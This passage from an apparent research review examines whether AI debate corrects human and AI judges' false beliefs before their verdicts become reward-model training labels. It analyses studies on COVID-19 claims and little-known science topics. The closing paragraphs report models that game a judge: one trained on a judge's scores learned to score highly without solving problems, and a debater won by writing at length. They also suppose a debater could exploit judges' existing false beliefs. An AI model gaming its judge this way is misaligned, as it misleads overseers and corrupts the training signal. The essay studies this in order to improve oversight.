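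A real network differs from that learner, and popular beliefs may also be hard for it to copy. The popular answer and the true answer are the same for most questions, so most of the training data fits both the rule of giving the popular answer and the rule of giving the true one. The network may start out strongly biased toward true answers, especially if it is already accurate on the subject, and the few examples of misconceptions may not be enough to overcome that bias.

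Misconceptions may also have too little in common to fit the single rule that the calculation above assumes. People name Sydney as Australia's capital because it is the country's best-known city, but they think cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because they have heard it from others. If a model treats these as unrelated exceptions, it has to learn each one separately, using only the labels on that question and closely related ones, and a rater's mistake about Australia won't make it wrong about knuckles.

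When raters pick the clearer or more helpful reply regardless of which answer they believe, their choices weaken the evidence for the true answer as well as the popular one.

It seems safer to assume that a model can learn popular beliefs easily. The main reason to doubt this is that misconceptions may have little in common, but this reason is weakest for errors that share an obvious cause, such as naming the best-known city.

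Researchers could test this by adapting the method of spoiling labels. They would train one copy of a model on real raters' labels and another on gold labels with the same number of errors placed at random. They would test both copies on misconceptions that appeared in the training questions and on others that didn't. If the first copy did worse than the second only on the misconceptions it had seen, it would have learned separate mistakes. If it also did worse on the new ones, it would have learned a more general rule to give the answer people expect.

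## Debate before raters who start from a false belief

If raters give up a false belief before they label anything, the reward model can't learn it from them. Debate might persuade them to give it up, because someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia would at least have to read the case for Canberra. Michael and colleagues couldn't test this with their debates, because nearly all of the judges began undecided. Two later studies recorded what each judge believed before the debate.

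### Asking before and after

Each judge reads two opposing answers, says which is right and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then follows a debate or a consultancy and answers again. The researchers compare the judge's first and second choices with the gold label.

The change in overall accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, because it combines corrections (judges who went from wrong to right) with new errors (judges who went from right to wrong). Suppose 100 judges answer a question and 40 are right at first. Two ways of helping them could give these results:

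| | Right before | Corrections | New errors | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 40 | 12 | 2 | 50 |
| Method B | 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Both methods raised accuracy by 10 points. With method A, a fifth of the judges who were initially wrong changed their answer, compared with only a twentieth of those who were initially right. With method B, half of each group changed their answer, as they would if everyone ignored the arguments and flipped a coin.

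If w is the share of judges who begin wrong, c the share of those who are corrected, and e the share of the others who make a new error, accuracy changes by

w·c − (1 − w)·e.

On a question where 60 of the 100 judges start with the correct answer, method A would still gain 5 points, while method B would lose 10. A method like B seems to help on questions where judges share a misconception and to do harm on other questions, although it gives judges no information about which answer is true.

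### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The team surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

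In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true. They could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages. Judges could question the debaters but couldn't see the sources. In each consultancy, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a side the researchers picked at random.

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
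| Debate, sceptical judges | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy did help the sceptics, and for them the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

The sceptics' gain from debate is weaker evidence about false beliefs than it seems. Before the debates, they were right about 62% of the claims, almost as often as the mainstream judges, so their general views had little effect on whether they judged a particular claim correctly. A better test is the 165 debate sessions in which a judge of either kind began with the wrong answer. Judges corrected themselves in 74 (45%) of these.

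Debate corrected judges less often when they were confident in their initial wrong answer. It corrected 62% of those who began with a confidence below 40 and 33% of those who began at 70 or above.

The comparison with consultancy also has a flaw. The 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage could therefore come from better or more practised judges. Initial accuracy was similar in the two groups of sessions, which suggests that the selected judges didn't know much more than the full group, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

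### Ten little-known topics

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tied the general belief more closely to the question. Their five experiments had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten narrower questions, each with a false answer that fits the false statement.

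For example, a participant might believe that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. One of the narrower questions is about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone with that belief will probably choose the false answer.

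About half the participants began with the false general belief. Their general and specific answers matched about two-thirds of the time, so this design was better than the COVID-19 study at finding people whose broader view led them to a wrong answer. The gold labels are less reliable, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from published sources and no specialist checked them. At least one label is debatable, since they counted it as true that 3D printing has produced human organs, which depends on what counts as an organ.

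In the main experiment, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on the question they had just answered. The number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%) (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, 41 of 80 people were right before and 39 after, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

Of the 92 people in the debate experiment, 45 held the false general belief. Nine of those 45 answered correctly before the debate and 20 did afterward, so 56% still chose the false answer even with the better method.

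### What debate changed

The two studies look more alike once corrections and new errors are separate. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| | Began wrong | Corrections | Began right | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 165 | 74 (45%) | 283 | 43 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 173 | 79 (46%) | 275 | 85 (31%) |
| Little-known topics, debate | 54 | 19 (35%) | 38 | 4 (11%) |
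| Little-known topics, consultancy | 39 | 16 (41%) | 41 | 18 (44%) |

Far fewer people gave up a right answer after debate than after consultancy, but debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers in either study. On the little-known topics, consultancy worked much like method B, changing about four in ten answers whether they were right or wrong.

This makes sense because consultants argued for the false answer about half the time, with nobody to reply. COVID-19 judges who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it. In a debate, they would also have heard a model defend that answer.

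It also means the comparison depends on how often the consultant is wrong. COVID-19 judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one. At those rates, judges would have done as well with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time as they did with debate, and better with a more accurate one. Recchia and colleagues, whose model was right 75% of the time, likewise found that arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

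### Related questions

If debate corrects the belief behind an answer, it should also help people answer other questions that depend on that belief. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people by changing the question after the debate. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or only a test flight.

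Accuracy was 50.6% on the questions asked before the debate and 58.4% on those asked after it. The second figure was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). The comparison is also less reliable here because the second set of questions may have been easier.

Final accuracy on the related questions was almost the same as on the questions people had read about, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. The experiment was too small to establish this. Accuracy on the related questions could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so a large loss of benefit is possible. Among people with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 31% on the first questions to 48% on the second, which is encouraging but no better than chance.

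### AI judges with instructions to believe something false

Both studies repeated their experiments with language models as judges. This is much cheaper than paying people, but if a model already answers correctly, researchers have to find a way to give it a false belief.

Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and gave it descriptions of their human participants, including age, politics and views on COVID-19. After a debate, GPT-4o with a description was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters had also seen the description and 77.3% if they hadn't. Without a description, it was right 69.8% of the time, and the human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

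Oddly, GPT-4o was more accurate with a description of a person, often a sceptical one, than either that person or GPT-4o alone. The descriptions didn't make it reproduce people's mistakes. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge's verdict 66% of the time with the description and 68% without it.

The team also tested AI judges, but not people, on 184 claims about climate change. Consultants who argued for the correct answer raised accuracy, those who argued for the incorrect answer lowered it sharply, and debate gave steadier results. Because 146 of the claims were true, a judge who always answered "true" would have been right on 79% of them.

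Carro and colleagues wrote the true or false general belief into the judge's instructions. With the false belief, the leading models they tested chose the right specific answer less than 20% of the time before the debate. Debate raised accuracy from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 18% to 27% for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Without an assigned belief, the same models were right at least 85% of the time before the debate, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%. Debate never significantly helped three small open models, partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. When told to hold the true belief, Gemma-3-4B, one of the three, was right 95% of the time if the true side opened the debate and 29% if the false side did.

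A model instructed to believe something is a poor substitute for a person who believes it. The instructions also told the judge to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept the false answer may have been acting out its assigned role. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The results from the 92 people are better evidence of how debate would affect human raters than the tens of thousands of AI judgments.

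### Panels with shared or mixed beliefs

Developers can also ask several raters to judge the same debate and combine their votes. Carro and colleagues estimated the effect by sorting 216 past participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was correct in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and in 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. No other method they tried with people reached an accuracy above 65.3%.

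Most of that improvement came from the debates. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals' accuracy rose from about 48% before the debates to 59% after, so voting added only a few points.

The result also depended heavily on who was in the group:

| Groups of three people, weighted vote | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| At least two began with the true general belief | 72.2% | 86.1% |
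| At least two began with the false general belief | 19.4% | 44.4% |
| All 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A shared false belief therefore persisted through both the debate and the vote in most of the groups where it was the majority view. Discussion didn't improve accuracy either in a separate experiment, where small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose.

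With AI judges, the researchers could choose the exact mix of beliefs. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that voted without discussion, the final vote was right 95% of the time when two copies had the true belief in their instructions and 12% of the time when two had the false one. In panels of seven, when four copies had the false belief, the vote was still right only 21% of the time.

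When copies of the same model discussed the debate, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer. In panels of three, minority judges who were right switched 26% of the time, and those who were wrong switched 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. False answers may be more persuasive in such groups, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and there was no evidence of the same pattern in the human groups.

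Mixed panels, which combined several models and gave each judge a different demographic description, did better. Minorities yielded to the majority more often when they were wrong than when they were right, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. But the instructions also instilled the false belief less reliably in these panels, so some judges who were supposed to be wrong could contribute the right answer. This may have helped as much as the variety of judges did.

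Other work suggests that using different models does not do enough to make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine models from seven developers had a φ of 0.391 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found lower correlations among ten open models judging pairs of replies, but even these were worth only 3.5 votes.

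Kohli's gold labels were the majority opinions of 100 people, so these "errors" are disagreements with people, and the models may have been right in some cases. The formula applies to both disagreements and factual errors, but it measures only how much the votes overlap, not whether the majority is right.

### What the verdicts would be worth as training labels

Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues trained a model on the judgments they collected, so the value of those judgments as training labels has to be estimated from how many are wrong and how the errors are distributed.

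After the debates on little-known topics, 42% of the verdicts were still wrong. If the errors were random, a reward model could still learn from the verdicts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human preferences after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. One model, DeBERTa, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of the pairs swapped and fell to chance only when 50% were swapped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%.

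However, learning from labels this inaccurate takes many more of them. A label's contribution to a vote is roughly proportional to the square of its accuracy's distance from 50%, so one label that is right 70.1% of the time, as after the COVID-19 debates, is worth about seven that are right 57.6% of the time.

If raters share the same errors, extra labels don't help, and what matters is whether more than half of the raters are right on a given question after the debate. Debate can change the majority answer. Suppose again that 60 of 100 raters think the capital of Australia is Sydney, and that debate affects them as it affected judges of the little-known topics. It would correct about 21 of the 60 and mislead about 4 of the other 40, leaving 57 in favour of Canberra. A reward model that learned the more common answer would then learn Canberra instead of Sydney.

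If 80 of the 100 raters had begun with Sydney, only 46 would favour Canberra after debate, and the reward model would still score Sydney higher. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores would shrink from 1.39 to 0.16, so a policy that already tended to write Canberra would be much less likely to switch to Sydney in training.

In general, most raters end up right if the share who begin wrong is below

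(½ − e) / (1 − e − c),

with c and e as defined above. This limit is about 73% at the rates for the little-known topics and 87% at the rates for the COVID-19 claims. For COVID-19 judges who began with a confidence of 70 or more, it is about 69%.

These limits assume that debate works equally well on every question, which is unlikely. Participants in the debate on little-known topics began with an average confidence of only 58 out of 100, so many of their false answers were closer to guesses than to firm beliefs. The studies also can't show whether errors were concentrated on particular questions, because the 92 judges were spread over up to 100 questions and the COVID-19 debates had fewer than four sessions per claim. A direct test would need dozens of people to judge the same debate about a misconception that most of them held.

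Developers might keep only the verdicts that judges are sure of. When Carro and colleagues kept only those with a confidence of at least 75 after debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. But in the main experiment, people with the false general belief finished slightly more confident than the others (70 compared with 66), though they were right much less often. Filtering by confidence would probably remove guesses more effectively than it would remove verdicts based on shared false beliefs.

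The debaters in both studies were also ordinary models instructed to argue, and training might make them better at exploiting a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Google DeepMind trained models on debate verdicts, using an AI judge and mathematics problems with known answers. According to the company's summary, a single model trained on the judge's scores learned to score highly without solving the problems, and debate reduced this.

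Even so, in early runs the critic soon took over the debates by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit how much it could write, and they expect debaters to exploit the judge unless such limits exist. A debater could gain a similar advantage over human judges by learning which false beliefs they already hold and building its arguments on them.
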